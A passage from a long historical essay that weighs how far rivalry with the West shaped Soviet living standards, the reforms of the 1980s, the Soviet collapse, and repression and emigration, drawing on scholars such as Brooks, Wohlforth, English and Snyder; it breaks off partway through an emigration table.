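East Germany offers a better test, because geography largely determined who could watch West German television. The broadcasts reached most of the country, but distance and hills kept them out of most of the Dresden district in the south-east. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this difference to study whether watching West German television weakened support for the Communist government.

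Between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, an East German institute surveyed 3,564 people from eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. To persuade people that their answers were anonymous, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Respondents said how far they agreed with Marxism-Leninism, how attached they felt to East Germany, and whether they approved of how the state used its power.

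Kern and Hainmueller compared districts rather than viewers and non-viewers, because people who disliked the government might have chosen to watch more West German television. About a third of the respondents in the Dresden district watched it at all, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. If television was the only relevant difference between the districts, any gap in support for the government must have come from the people whose viewing depended on where they lived. Suppose support was 0.1 points higher outside Dresden. Since the share of viewers was also about 66 percentage points higher outside Dresden, the effect on each of these people would be 0.1 divided by 0.66, or about 0.15 points.

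After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics, Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television raised support for the East German regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, an increase they put at 11 to 15 percent. Most scholars had expected it to lower support. It also made people noticeably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Kern and Hainmueller argue that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours of escape each evening made life under communism easier to bear.

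Applications to emigrate fit this explanation fairly well. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without West German television had about 6 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with at least partial reception. In the small town of Weissenberg, officials begged the authorities not to remove an illegal satellite dish, saying that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The national pattern fits less well, since East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest application rate of the eight districts.

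The method depends on Dresden being otherwise similar to the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller checked this against 24 social and economic measures and the results of the 1946 elections, and found no sign that it was unusual. They could not rule out that people in Dresden were annoyed because other East Germans had something they did not. That annoyance would have lowered support in Dresden, and television might have done little to raise it elsewhere. The survey also covered only young people.

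Other evidence from East Germany suggests that contact with the West had more than one effect. *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations*, which uses the same gap in reception, finds that West German television made people want more material goods. Meyen and Scheu are among those who doubt that Western media brought down the Wall. Visits from Westerners may have done more political damage than television. A 1972 agreement made visits from West Germany easier, but some districts remained more restricted than others. The less restricted districts received more visitors, and in the transition to democracy they had more protests and gave the Communists fewer votes.

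Soviet listeners did not share a language and a recent history with the people they heard about, and radio could not show them a West German kitchen. But if most of them also tuned in for music, the size of the audience is a poor measure of how much the broadcasts harmed the Soviet leadership.

### How the leadership responded

Soviet leaders tried to raise living standards while limiting what people heard about the West. In 1971 they approved a five-year plan that, for the first time, called for consumer goods to grow faster than machinery and other producer goods. Bad harvests in 1972 and 1975 left factories short of raw materials, and the next plan put heavy industry first again. Investment in agriculture stayed high, but consumption made up a slightly smaller share of GNP in 1979 than in 1970. Some officials still thought too much comfort was morally dangerous, and Petr Masherov, the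 party chief in Belorussia, warned against "the cult of things".

The government also bought Western technology to make consumer goods. In the 1960s it ordered a complete car plant from the Italian firm Fiat and built it at Tolyatti, on the Volga. Li reports that in the early 1970s the plant's car, the Zhiguli, cost less than 1,000 rubles to make and sold for 5,500, almost four years' pay for an average worker. The state used profits from such expensive goods to help subsidise necessities. Car ownership rose from 2 per 100 households in 1970 to 8 in 1979.

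Food was much more expensive for the state. It kept shop prices low while paying farms more for their produce, and by 1987 butter that cost 8.20 rubles to produce was selling for 3.40. Between 1976 and 1980, subsidies for meat and milk came to about 20 billion rubles a year. That was more than the published defence budget, though about a fifth of the CIA's estimate of actual military spending. Grain imports, much of them for animal feed, rose from about 15 million tons a year in the early 1970s to more than 50 million in 1984, and the government sometimes had to pay for them with gold.

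Fear of unrest, prompted by events within the Soviet bloc, was an important reason for this generosity. According to Li, falling wages and rising prices had helped to set off the uprisings in East Berlin in 1953 and in Poland and Hungary in 1956, as well as the Polish strikes of 1980. Soviet leaders concluded that raising food prices was dangerous. The Polish workers' actions probably worried them more than American workers' living standards did.

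The leadership also responded by jamming Western radio. It began jamming the Voice of America and the BBC in 1948, and as relations with the West changed it stopped in 1963, resumed during the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973 and resumed in 1980. It jammed Radio Liberty continuously from the station's first day in 1953 until November 1988. Jamming cost considerably more than the broadcasts, and it only partly worked. After August 1980 about half of listeners tuned in less often, but by 1984 the weekly audience was as large as before. Within a year of the end of jamming, Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from 10 to nearly 17 percent of adults.

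The state also made it a crime to spread information heard on foreign stations. To win listeners back, it launched a domestic station, Mayak, in 1964, with more news and popular music, and a modern television news programme, *Vremya*, in 1968. Limits on travel kept most people from seeing the West, but in the 1970s the authorities let many Jews, Germans and Armenians emigrate, and the emigrants wrote home.

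### Did discontent cost the rulers anything?

Discontent did not threaten the leadership's hold on power in the 1970s. Strikes over food were usually short and local, and ended when the authorities rushed in supplies. Few workers joined the dissident movement, and many intellectuals distrusted them. When a Ukrainian miner, Vladimir Klebanov, tried to start an independent trade union in 1977, Moscow dissidents kept their distance and the authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital.

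The economic damage was larger. Extra pay did little to motivate people who could not find anything worth buying, and in 1976 some workers in Tula reportedly refused a bonus for this reason. Savings deposits grew more than sevenfold between 1965 and 1978, partly because people had nowhere to spend their money. Workers unhappy with their housing or local shops changed jobs, and one Soviet economist estimated that each change lost an average of 28 working days. Families spent nearly two hours a day shopping, some of it during working hours. The CIA thought the leadership tolerated high job turnover, heavy drinking and the black market as safety valves.

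Most of these losses came from shortages, and a worker who had never heard of America would still have had little reason to work hard for money he could not spend. Comparison with the West had more effect on what people expected. In 1976 the party journal *Kommunist* admitted that contact with capitalist countries was raising the material expectations of Soviet citizens, especially the young. As expectations rose, each improvement at home earned the leadership less gratitude. This put some outside pressure on leaders to treat citizens better, but the pressure was weak. The meat and milk subsidies came to about 3 percent of GNP, and leaders paid them while leaving the military's share of output almost unchanged.

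In a late-1970s study based on 4,496 interviews with urban travellers, party members were as likely as other people to use Western radio for news, but much less likely to discuss what they had heard (Parta, *Western Radio's Place in the USSR Media Environment*). Disappointment among the party members who listened could harm the leadership more than grumbling in a food queue, because they ran the factories and ministries and advised on policy.

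## How much did falling behind the West cause the reforms of the 1980s?

Falling behind the West was probably the main reason the Soviet Union gave up the arms race. It had less influence on Gorbachev's reforms at home, and it did little directly to break up the state in 1991. These events are easy to treat as one because they all happened within about six years under one leader. Even the link with the arms race is debatable, since the Soviet Union had trailed the United States for decades without changing its policy.

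### Twenty-five years of slowing growth

In the 1950s the Soviet economy grew by 6 to 10 percent a year, according to CIA figures in political scientist Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*. In 1962 and 1963 growth fell below 2.5 percent. Bad weather for farming caused much of that drop, and the recovery was limited. Official Soviet statistics, the CIA's estimates and those of the Russian economist G.I. Khanin give different growth rates, but all show growth slowing from 1960 onwards.

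Brooks and Wohlforth find a sharper break in the mid-1970s. Growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980, and Gregory, in a Hoover Institution essay, puts growth at about 2 percent a year in the five years before Gorbachev took office. Foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11 percent between 1981 and 1985, although research took a growing share of national income. The Soviet Union also became the first industrial country where life expectancy and infant mortality worsened in peacetime.

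Growth of 2 percent was worth less in the Soviet Union than in a market economy. Soviet goods wore out quickly, so a larger part of each year's output went on replacing them, and some products that counted towards growth were useless.

In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. That gap would reduce an economy from 58 percent of its rival's size to about 53 percent in ten years. The CIA's estimates from 1984 show a smaller loss, from 58 percent of American output in 1975 to 55 percent in the early 1980s, while a later CIA series shows Soviet output peaking relative to America's in 1970. On any of these figures, the Soviet economy had not shrunk much relative to the American one, but it had stopped catching up, and the party had promised to overtake the United States.

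Small differences in growth have alarmed other great powers. Between 1893 and 1913 the British economy grew by 56 percent and the German economy by 90 percent. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that this gap was enough to make Britain cut back its commitments and seek better relations with its rivals.

### Why decline might lead to retreat

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline pushed the Soviet Union into retrenchment, which means cutting a state's military and foreign commitments to fit its shrinking relative means. Their argument rests on four claims:

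- The decline was real and lasting.
- Soviet leaders saw it.
- In a world with two great powers, those leaders had only one country to measure themselves against.
- Retrenchment was the most likely response.

They apply this argument to Soviet foreign policy and do not claim that it explains the collapse of the state.

There is good evidence that the leaders saw the decline. Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards contain many worried remarks about the country's relative power. Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo member under Gorbachev, recalled assuming that industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen. In 1982 Brezhnev gathered his military commanders to lecture them about controlling spending.

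The claim about a single yardstick is more theoretical. When Britain declined, it had several rivals and could hope that they would use their new strength against each other, whereas anything the Soviet Union lost went to the United States and its allies, which included most of the world's advanced economies. The Soviet Union was also the weaker superpower. A leading state can decline for a long time and still be the strongest, but a challenger that stops gaining has to reconsider why it is competing.

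In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth (2000) sets out three ways Moscow could have responded: lash out to try to reverse the decline by force or intimidation, hold fast and pay the rising costs, or retrench. Lashing out at a stronger, nuclear-armed rival made no sense. Gorbachev began with something close to holding fast. He included higher military spending in the 1986–1990 plan, approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to Soviet clients in the developing world. He expected faster growth at home to pay for all this.

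The growth did not come. These figures, which Brooks and Wohlforth collected, show how the economy did instead.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP growth (percent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
| Budget deficit (percent of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Government's internal debt (percent of GDP) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 | n/a |
| Balance of payments in convertible currencies ($ billion) | 0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 | −11.8 (first half) | n/a |

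The growth in 1986 came from a good harvest. By 1988 the policy had clearly failed, and in December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. The Politburo discussed publishing the true cost of defence to quiet critics at home. Gorbachev refused, because the cuts would look absurdly small next to the real figure.

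Brooks and Wohlforth also looked at Soviet hardliners to see whether only people with liberal ideas had thought the country was in decline. Many hardliners had thought so too. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup, said years later that the country "simply lacked the power to oppose" the NATO states. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who hanged himself when the coup failed, had written that the economic means for military confrontation were exhausted by the mid-1980s. Even Oleg Baklanov, who had tried to defend the arms budget by saying that it took less than 12 percent of output, later conceded that it might have been 15 percent.

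### Did it take Gorbachev?

The political scientist Robert English accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was enough. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), he faults Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. According to a Hoover Institution account, the new thinking's most important innovation was to drop Lenin's view of world politics as a struggle between capital and labour. The Soviet Union would try to join the existing international system and stop maintaining a rival one.

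These ideas were older than the slump. America's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2001), a review of English's book, describes how they developed after Stalin's death among Westernising intellectuals in research institutes that the state founded in the 1950s and 1960s. The ideas are therefore hard to explain as simply a reaction to the economic figures of the late 1970s.

English also doubts that the leaders felt much pressure. He thinks most were "mired in corruption" and would have been content to muddle through indefinitely. He argues that the Politburo faced far less pressure than a similar slump would put on leaders in a pluralistic state. This is an important objection to the idea that a foreign rival can stand in for elections. Decline made the old policy more expensive, but Soviet leaders could pass much of the expense on to people who could not remove them.

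In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply that they claimed only that retrenchment was the most likely response, not that it was inevitable. They challenge English to find a real alternative. English cites General Gareev, who said he and his chief had wanted to drop dependent states in the developing world, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching American weapons one for one. As Brooks and Wohlforth observe, this was a programme of retrenchment. Gareev also wanted fewer troops in Eastern Europe and a smaller army.

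English suspects that Yazov supported the cuts out of careerism, since he owed his post to Gorbachev. Any minister's memories deserve that suspicion, but Yazov seems to have considered the cuts seriously while in office. He had military historians study every Russian military reform since the early sixteenth century, and the tsarist government's troop cuts after the Crimean War impressed him most.

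Brooks and Wohlforth concede, however, that they were much more concerned with how the new thinkers sold their ideas to sceptics than with where the ideas came from. Economic decline can explain why Yegor Ligachev, a conservative, accepted defence cuts but still not explain why Gorbachev wanted a different relationship with the West. Brown's *Perestroika và sự kết thúc Chiến tranh Lạnh* (2007), the Vietnamese translation of an article based on Politburo minutes and memoirs, gives most of the credit for ending the Cold War to a combination of new leadership, new ideas and the established power of Soviet institutions. Institutional power mattered because it let a general secretary impose unusual ideas on colleagues who disliked them.

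An essay in Baltic Worlds imagines that Gorbachev had died in December 1984 instead of Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, who did die that month. The essay argues that history would then have gone very differently. A more conventional leader would still have faced the same bills, and I would expect—

on the hardliners' own testimony—some cuts in military spending. Whether he would have made them as quickly, or let Eastern Europe go without a fight, is much less certain.

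### What leaders saw abroad

Several of the reformers had seen the West. Gorbachev travelled in Italy, France, Belgium and West Germany in the 1970s, when he was a regional party chief, and he recalls in his memoirs wondering why people at home lived worse. In 1983 he toured Canada, where Alexander Yakovlev had been ambassador for ten years, and the two men talked at length about what was wrong with their country. Yakovlev returned to Moscow that year to run the institute that Arzumanyan had once directed. In his memoirs, he describes the institute's extensive work on how far the Soviet Union was falling behind.

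In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, by then Gorbachev's most prominent critic, made an unplanned visit to a supermarket in Houston. He later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people, and an aide thought the visit had destroyed what was left of Yeltsin's faith in communism.

Brooks and Wohlforth find passages like these, about Western living standards or military technology, in every new thinker's memoirs. But the new thinkers wrote their memoirs after communism had failed, when stories of early doubts made them look good. Earlier visits to the West had also produced very different results. Khrushchev toured the United States in 1959, and two years later his party promised to overtake it. Yakovlev spent a year at Columbia University in the late 1950s and went on to write books attacking American policy.

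Travel probably mattered most to people who already had doubts, because it gave them evidence that Soviet ministries had not edited. Yeltsin's visit came too late to influence the reforms of 1987 and 1988, but it may have helped turn him towards the market, which he advocated while Gorbachev was still trying to save socialism.

### Two decades without deep reform

Falling behind the West does not easily explain the timing of the reforms, because the slowdown was publicly known long before the 1980s. In December 1964 the New York Times reported the Soviet premier's complaints about lagging production, and in January 1970 it put Brezhnev's account of the country's economic problems on its front page. The historian Mark Kramer raised a related objection to Wohlforth's work. He argued that leaders were already worried about relative decline in 1980, but that neither Brezhnev nor his two successors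 would have considered the liberalising steps that Gorbachev took.

Wohlforth answers that a slump looks temporary until it has lasted for years, and that governments try familiar remedies first. This explanation fits the years after 1975 well, but it is less convincing if the trouble was already obvious in the late 1960s, as Trachtenberg maintains in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (2014).

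Trachtenberg thinks economic weakness was already restraining Soviet foreign policy under Brezhnev. His main evidence is a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, when Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He mentioned the risk of Western sanctions and said the leadership had to think first of its own country, and nobody at the meeting contradicted him.

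The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so the Politburo's decision not to send troops was never tested. The Politburo had also sent an army into Afghanistan only two years earlier. Still, the record suggests that the cost of confronting the West was affecting Soviet decisions, at least in Europe, before Gorbachev took power.

At home, the same worries led only to two decades of minor adjustments. High oil prices partly explain this. The Soviet Union exported oil, and the price rises of the 1970s helped it pay for foreign grain and machinery without changing how its own farms and factories worked. The leaders' age also mattered. Gorbachev was the first general secretary since Stalin who had not begun his rise during Stalin's purges.

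### Other communist states

China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba also faced much richer capitalist rivals, but they responded in different ways. China began market reforms in 1979, inspired by the rapid growth of Japan and other Asian economies, and its economy was growing by almost 10 percent a year by the time Gorbachev took office. Vietnam's party adopted market reforms in December 1986, and both parties kept their monopoly of power. North Korea kept its command economy while South Korea grew far richer, and in 1986 Fidel Castro closed Cuba's private farmers' markets. All four ruling parties were still in power more than thirty years after the Soviet party lost it.

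A richer rival is therefore not enough to cause economic reform, let alone political freedom. Gregory explains how a dictator can stay in power while the economy fails, as long as he can still reward his supporters. Poverty may even help him, because an official post is worth more when there are few other ways to live well. Some rulers may block modernisation if it threatens those rewards.

The comparison with Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba is limited because all three received Soviet aid, which softened the effects of their own failures, and none was trying to match the United States as a military power. The Soviet Union had no patron and was competing to be the leading military power. These cases are therefore better evidence about domestic reform than about the arms race.

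China may also have influenced Moscow directly. Gregory suggests that China's success influenced Gorbachev's reforms more than comparison with the West did, because it showed that a communist government could change its economy and grow faster. If so, some of the outside pressure on Soviet leaders came from another communist state. But Gorbachev did not follow the Chinese example closely, since he weakened the party's control while the Chinese leaders were careful to keep theirs.

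### The end of the arms race

Competition with the West played its largest part in the reforms of the 1980s. Most Soviet military spending was meant to match the United States and its allies, whose growing lead in technology made it more expensive to keep up. Hardliners and reformers largely agreed that the country could not continue as it was. Programmes such as the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) added to their worry, but the wider economic and technological gap mattered more.

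Nuclear weapons made it safer for the Soviet Union to retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that these weapons gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety, and Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any explanation of the collapse must make them central. A Soviet government that feared invasion might instead have responded to decline by demanding more of its people.

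Western strength did not determine how far the Soviet retreat would go. Brooks and Wohlforth think Gorbachev would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens had not risen against their governments. By then, using force would have been very expensive. East Germany was almost bankrupt in November 1989 and needed new Western credits to survive, which a crackdown would have cut off. Gorbachev's dislike of bloodshed and the expense of using force both gave him reason to avoid it, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

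### Liberalisation at home

Rivalry with the West gave Gorbachev a reason to try something drastic, but it did not require him to liberalise. A few months before he took office, he said that only faster growth would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. His early policies reflected this pressure to improve economic performance. Brooks and Wohlforth find that he made no effort to spend more on consumers in his first years in office.

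Part of the later liberalisation came from Gorbachev's fight with the bureaucracy. He had seen the ministries smother Kosygin's 1965 reform, and according to Gregory he appealed to the public and the party for support because he feared they would do the same to his. He also gave managers and bureaucrats more to gain. Kosygin had taken power from the planners and offered factory managers only modest bonuses. Gorbachev let managers set up their own banks, deal with foreign firms and form cooperatives with almost no limit on earnings, while bureaucrats could profit by selling licences. The West was richer in both 1965 and 1987, so the different results had more to do with who led the reform and who stood to benefit.

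Competitive elections and a freer press are even harder to trace to the economic gap, since China was growing quickly without either. Not Even Past, reviewing one of Brown's books on Gorbachev, describes him as coming to believe that he could not achieve his aims without transforming the whole system. Comparison with the West probably helped him reach that view, but other Soviet leaders had made the same comparison without reaching it.

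### The collapse of the state

Competition with the West contributed least to the collapse. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, shows that Soviet productivity was still growing slowly until 1987. From 1990, real incomes fell by a third in four years. A gradual loss of ground to the United States cannot by itself explain such a sudden fall. Harrison also doubts that the gap between what Soviet consumers wanted and what they could buy was enough to cause the collapse, since most economies have such a gap and survive.

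Gorbachev's own mistakes explain the timing better. As he dismantled central planning, he allowed more freedom to trade but kept controlled prices, so in 1990 a well-connected dealer could buy three tons of crude oil for a dollar and sell it abroad for $300. *A ship without a captain*, a review in Engelsberg Ideas of Vladislav Zubok's history of the collapse, reports Zubok's view that the new law on enterprises gave people a legal basis for looting the state. Harrison himself traces the economic collapse to the state losing its power to coerce, with the miners' strikes of 1989 as the trigger.

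Oil prices also played a part. They fell by about half in 1986, which helps to explain why the country ran short of foreign currency. Yegor Gaidar, who later directed Russia's first market reforms, dated the Soviet collapse from Saudi Arabia's decision in 1985 to pump more oil. But Gorbachev had begun to change the economy before the price fell, so the fall can't explain why he set out to do it.

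Falling behind the West contributed to the reforms mainly by making a Soviet leader willing to take risks. Gregory calls growth of 2 percent "far from fatal" and thinks its main effect was to push the leadership into dangerous experiments. Without them, the Soviet Union might have stagnated for many more years.

A struggle inside the Soviet state finally ended it. In 1991 Gorbachev's Soviet government and Yeltsin's Russian government fought over who would rule, while other republics moved towards independence. The contest between the two governments is central to Zubok's book, according to American Affairs. The American government was not pressing for a break-up. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush told the Ukrainian parliament that the United States would not support "suicidal nationalism".

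## Did rivalry with the West soften Soviet rule or harden it?

Rivalry with the West did both, but it hardened Soviet rule much more than it softened it. In the 1930s Stalin used the danger from abroad to justify the harshest years of Soviet rule, which affected almost everyone in the country. In the 1970s his successors wanted trade and recognition from the West, and for a few years they let more people leave and arrested fewer critics. This restraint mainly helped would-be emigrants and a small number of dissidents.

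### "Those who fall behind get beaten"

On 4 February 1931 Stalin addressed a Moscow conference of 728 factory directors, officials and workers. Industrial output had grown by 25 percent in 1930, short of a target of 31 to 32 percent, and the managers were about to promise 45 percent for 1931. Some people were asking whether the country could slow down a little. Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, answered that it had to speed up. He listed Russia's defeats by Mongol khans, Turkish beys, Swedish feudal lords, Polish and Lithuanian gentry, British and French capitalists and Japanese barons, and blamed them all on its backwardness. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," he said, and the Soviet Union had to catch up in ten years or it would "go under".

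Rivalry with the West pushed the Soviet state to industrialize but did not require it to improve people's lives, and it gave Stalin a reason to refuse them any relief. The state forced peasants onto collective farms to get grain and workers for industry, and deported many who resisted. Millions died in the famine of 1932–33.

Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months after the speech. In 1942 Soviet factories made about four times as many tanks as German factories did, although Germany had occupied much of the country. A defender of Stalin could say that he had been right about the deadline. But the police arrested about two-thirds of the army's senior officers between 1937 and 1941, and most of them were shot. Stalin may have believed that these men would side with an invader, but purging them was a terrible way to prepare an army, so fear of foreign attack explains the purge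 much less well than it explains the tank factories.

The threat was also less immediate in 1931 than Stalin made it sound. In the same speech he claimed that industrial output was falling sharply in every capitalist country. Japan did not invade Manchuria, on the Soviet border, until that September, and Hitler did not take power until 1933.

In *The Gorbachev Revolution*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) argues that Soviet leaders both faced a foreign threat and exaggerated it. He thinks international pressure gave Stalin both a motive and an opportunity to smash old institutions. The party also stirred up fear by exploiting memories of a war scare in 1927, when no invasion came. It directed workers' grievances at richer peasants, private traders, engineers trained under the tsars and the opposition inside the party, who were all supposedly working with foreign imperialists.

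Stalin used the same technique on factory managers. He told them that some old engineers had turned to sabotage, partly because enemies abroad kept making them "offers". He cited two recent show trials as warnings. A foreign enemy was a convenient explanation for a broken machine or a missed target. Snyder adds that young party militants had their own reason to exaggerate foreign subversion, because each purge of older officials opened jobs for them.

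### An enemy worth having

The institutions Stalin built in the name of catching up with the West outlived the emergency. Snyder argues that by the late 1940s party officials and the arms industry were using the foreign threat mainly to protect their own positions. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's longtime foreign minister, opposed relaxing tensions with the West after Stalin's death because he thought it would make the communist countries less vigilant. He also warned, correctly, that softening Stalin's image would lead to unrest in Eastern Europe.

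The rivalry also won the leadership some public support. Field (1985), an article on Soviet health care, opens with the historian Stephen Cohen's view that the Soviet system was stable because it gave most citizens security, national pride and modest improvements in living standards. Much of that pride came from being a superpower. The command economy was bad at making consumer goods such as shoes, but it made enough weapons to support the country's claim to that status.

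Gorbachev lost some of this support when he made peace. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the end of the Cold War eased the burden of defence spending but left him looking for new excuses for the country's other misfortunes. Food queues and censorship were easier to defend in a country that was supposed to be on a war footing.

### Did Western pressure keep the system going?

If a foreign enemy helped Soviet hardliners, Western hostility may have prolonged Soviet rule. The best-known advocate of this view was George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1947 article became the basis for the policy of containing Soviet expansion. In *Neither Major Party Can Claim Credit for Ending the Cold War* (Deseret News, 1992), he wrote that the more Moscow saw American leaders as committed to a military solution, the more the party and police tightened their controls. He blamed the belligerent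 tone of American policy more than the weapons, some of which he considered justified.

Kennan's main example is the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet forces shot down in 1960. He thought Khrushchev had been the best hope for liberalisation until the incident humiliated him and forced him into a more hostile line. The KGB's count of political convictions does not fit this example well. Andropov's report of December 1975, translated by the National Security Archive, lists 3,448 people sentenced for anti-Soviet agitation between 1958 and 1966, including 1,416 in 1958, two years before the U-2 incident. Over the next eight years, the average was about 254 a year. From 1967 to 1975 it was about 176, even though the later count includes a second offence, spreading false statements about the Soviet system. Convictions are only one measure of repression, so Kennan could still be right about censorship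 or reforms that Khrushchev never attempted.

Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, told The Moscow Times in *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?* that Reagan's confrontations had probably delayed the end of the Cold War by two to three years. Maddux's *Cold War Termination* summarises Garthoff's reasoning that Washington's hard line, including Reagan's rhetoric, made Soviet officials more resistant to Gorbachev's initiatives. Robert English thinks the hard line may also have made it harder for Gorbachev to gain power. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein also argued, in their 1994 book *We All Lost the Cold War*, that the American build-up prolonged the conflict, and that Gorbachev sought an accommodation because he wanted to reform the economy. Gorbachev himself said, "I think we all lost the Cold War, particularly the Soviet Union," in an interview described by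 Kaiser (2004) in *Gorbachev*.

Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* makes the opposite case, arguing that by 1985 a campaign by Reagan's officials had left Gorbachev with few alternatives to seeking a settlement. In his account, they worked to push down the oil price, block sales of technology, and support Solidarity in Poland and the resistance in Afghanistan. The Moscow Times objected that Schweizer had no policy document setting out such a plan. Other defenders of Reagan cite two presidential directives from 1982 and early 1983, which show that Washington had a strategy but not that it worked. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) summarises that strategy as building strength, pushing back Soviet expansion, encouraging change inside the Soviet empire and negotiating.

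Soviet witnesses disagree about the effect of American pressure. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general quoted in American Heritage, called American policy in the 1980s "a catalyst for the collapse of the Soviet Union". Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Chernyaev, Gorbachev and Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, denied that American military power had intimidated them.

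Both sides could be partly right, because a build-up can make the old Soviet policy more expensive while also helping the officials who want to keep it. But a long delay is plausible only if Soviet leaders would have liberalised earlier had the West left them alone. Maddux finds that historians on all sides see little chance of major change before 1985. That is compatible with Garthoff's delay of two or three years, which would have mattered a great deal to someone in a labour camp, but not with a much longer one.

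### What Helsinki changed

The case that rivalry softened Soviet rule begins with the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement Brezhnev badly wanted. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the countries of Europe signed it in August 1975. It appealed to Moscow mainly because it accepted Europe's post-war borders. In return, Moscow agreed to humanitarian provisions on matters such as family reunions and the flow of information. According to the National Security Archive (2006), Brezhnev did not fully appreciate what these provisions could lead to, and thought he had an understanding with Washington that neither side would interfere in the other's internal affairs.

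Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, including the humanitarian articles. The human rights activist Lyudmila Alexeyeva, whose history of Soviet dissent is excerpted by the National Security Archive, thought the government would not have done this unless it believed the human rights movement was finished. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report on whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises. Similar groups soon appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and Georgia. They sent their reports to the governments that had signed the Final Act, and the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance.

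The KGB arrested unusually few human rights activists in 1975 and 1976. The National Security Archive attributes this to concern for détente (the easing of relations with the West) and for the position of West European communist parties. The French and Italian parties had been criticising Soviet abuses, so some of the pressure for restraint came from fellow communists rather than Western governments.

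Even then, the leadership did not intend to stop jailing dissidents. National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) summarizes a report in which Andropov concluded that the arrests would have to continue despite foreign attention. Convictions had also been falling long before Helsinki, but some of this apparent restraint was a shift to a quieter and easier form of control. The KGB called people in for a warning and kept a file that it could reopen at the next sign of dissent. In Wilson Center's *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (1975), a report from that October, the KGB told the party that it was stepping up this work. It had warned 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974, or nearly 16,000 a year, about 90 for every conviction at the average rate of the time.

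The restraint ended quickly. On 20 January 1977 the party leadership approved measures against Orlov and three other activists. Jimmy Carter, who made human rights a central issue in relations with Moscow, became president the same day, so nothing he did in office could have provoked the decision. The National Security Archive suggests that the leadership had begun to see the movement as a real danger and to expect less from détente. Arrests and long sentences increased sharply in 1979 and peaked in 1983. By then the authorities had arrested or exiled all of the Moscow group's founders.

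Foreign opinion still affected how the authorities handled the trials. Anatoly Shcharansky, a founder of the group who also campaigned for Jewish emigration, was arrested in March 1977. A year later the KGB and the prosecutors were still advising the party to wait for a politically suitable moment to try him and several others, according to a memorandum in Bukovsky Archive's *Helsinki Groups & “spies”* (2016). In June 1978 the Politburo discussed what Dobrynin might tell Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state. Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky’s upcoming trial* (2018) includes a suggestion that Dobrynin mention evidence of Shcharansky's links with the CIA. Concern for American opinion delayed the trial and influenced how Moscow presented it, but the court still sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years in July.

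The National Security Archive credits the Helsinki groups with helping create the conditions for Gorbachev's reforms. The groups left a standard that later reformers could use. In 1990 Russia's supreme court annulled Orlov's conviction, ruling that criticising officials for breaking international human rights agreements was no crime. But by 1985 the CIA thought the KGB had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. The reforms came from inside the party, and the groups' influence on the reformers is plausible but hard to measure.

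### Who was allowed to leave?

Emigration offers a better test, because there are yearly figures and the United States tied trade terms to it. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on emigrants with higher education. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. It became law in January 1975. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* reports that the amendment's supporters credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews.

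The figures below come mainly from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), including its *Soviet Aliya Figures* (for the years up to 1972), *Some 29,000 Jews Left USSR in 1978, the Highest in Five Years*, and *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. The early figures count only arrivals in Israel. The 1990 figure, from EBSCO's *Soviet Jewish immigrants*, is approximate.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
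|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 982 | |
| 1971 | 12,687 | |
| 1972 | 32,000 | First missile agreements; education tax |
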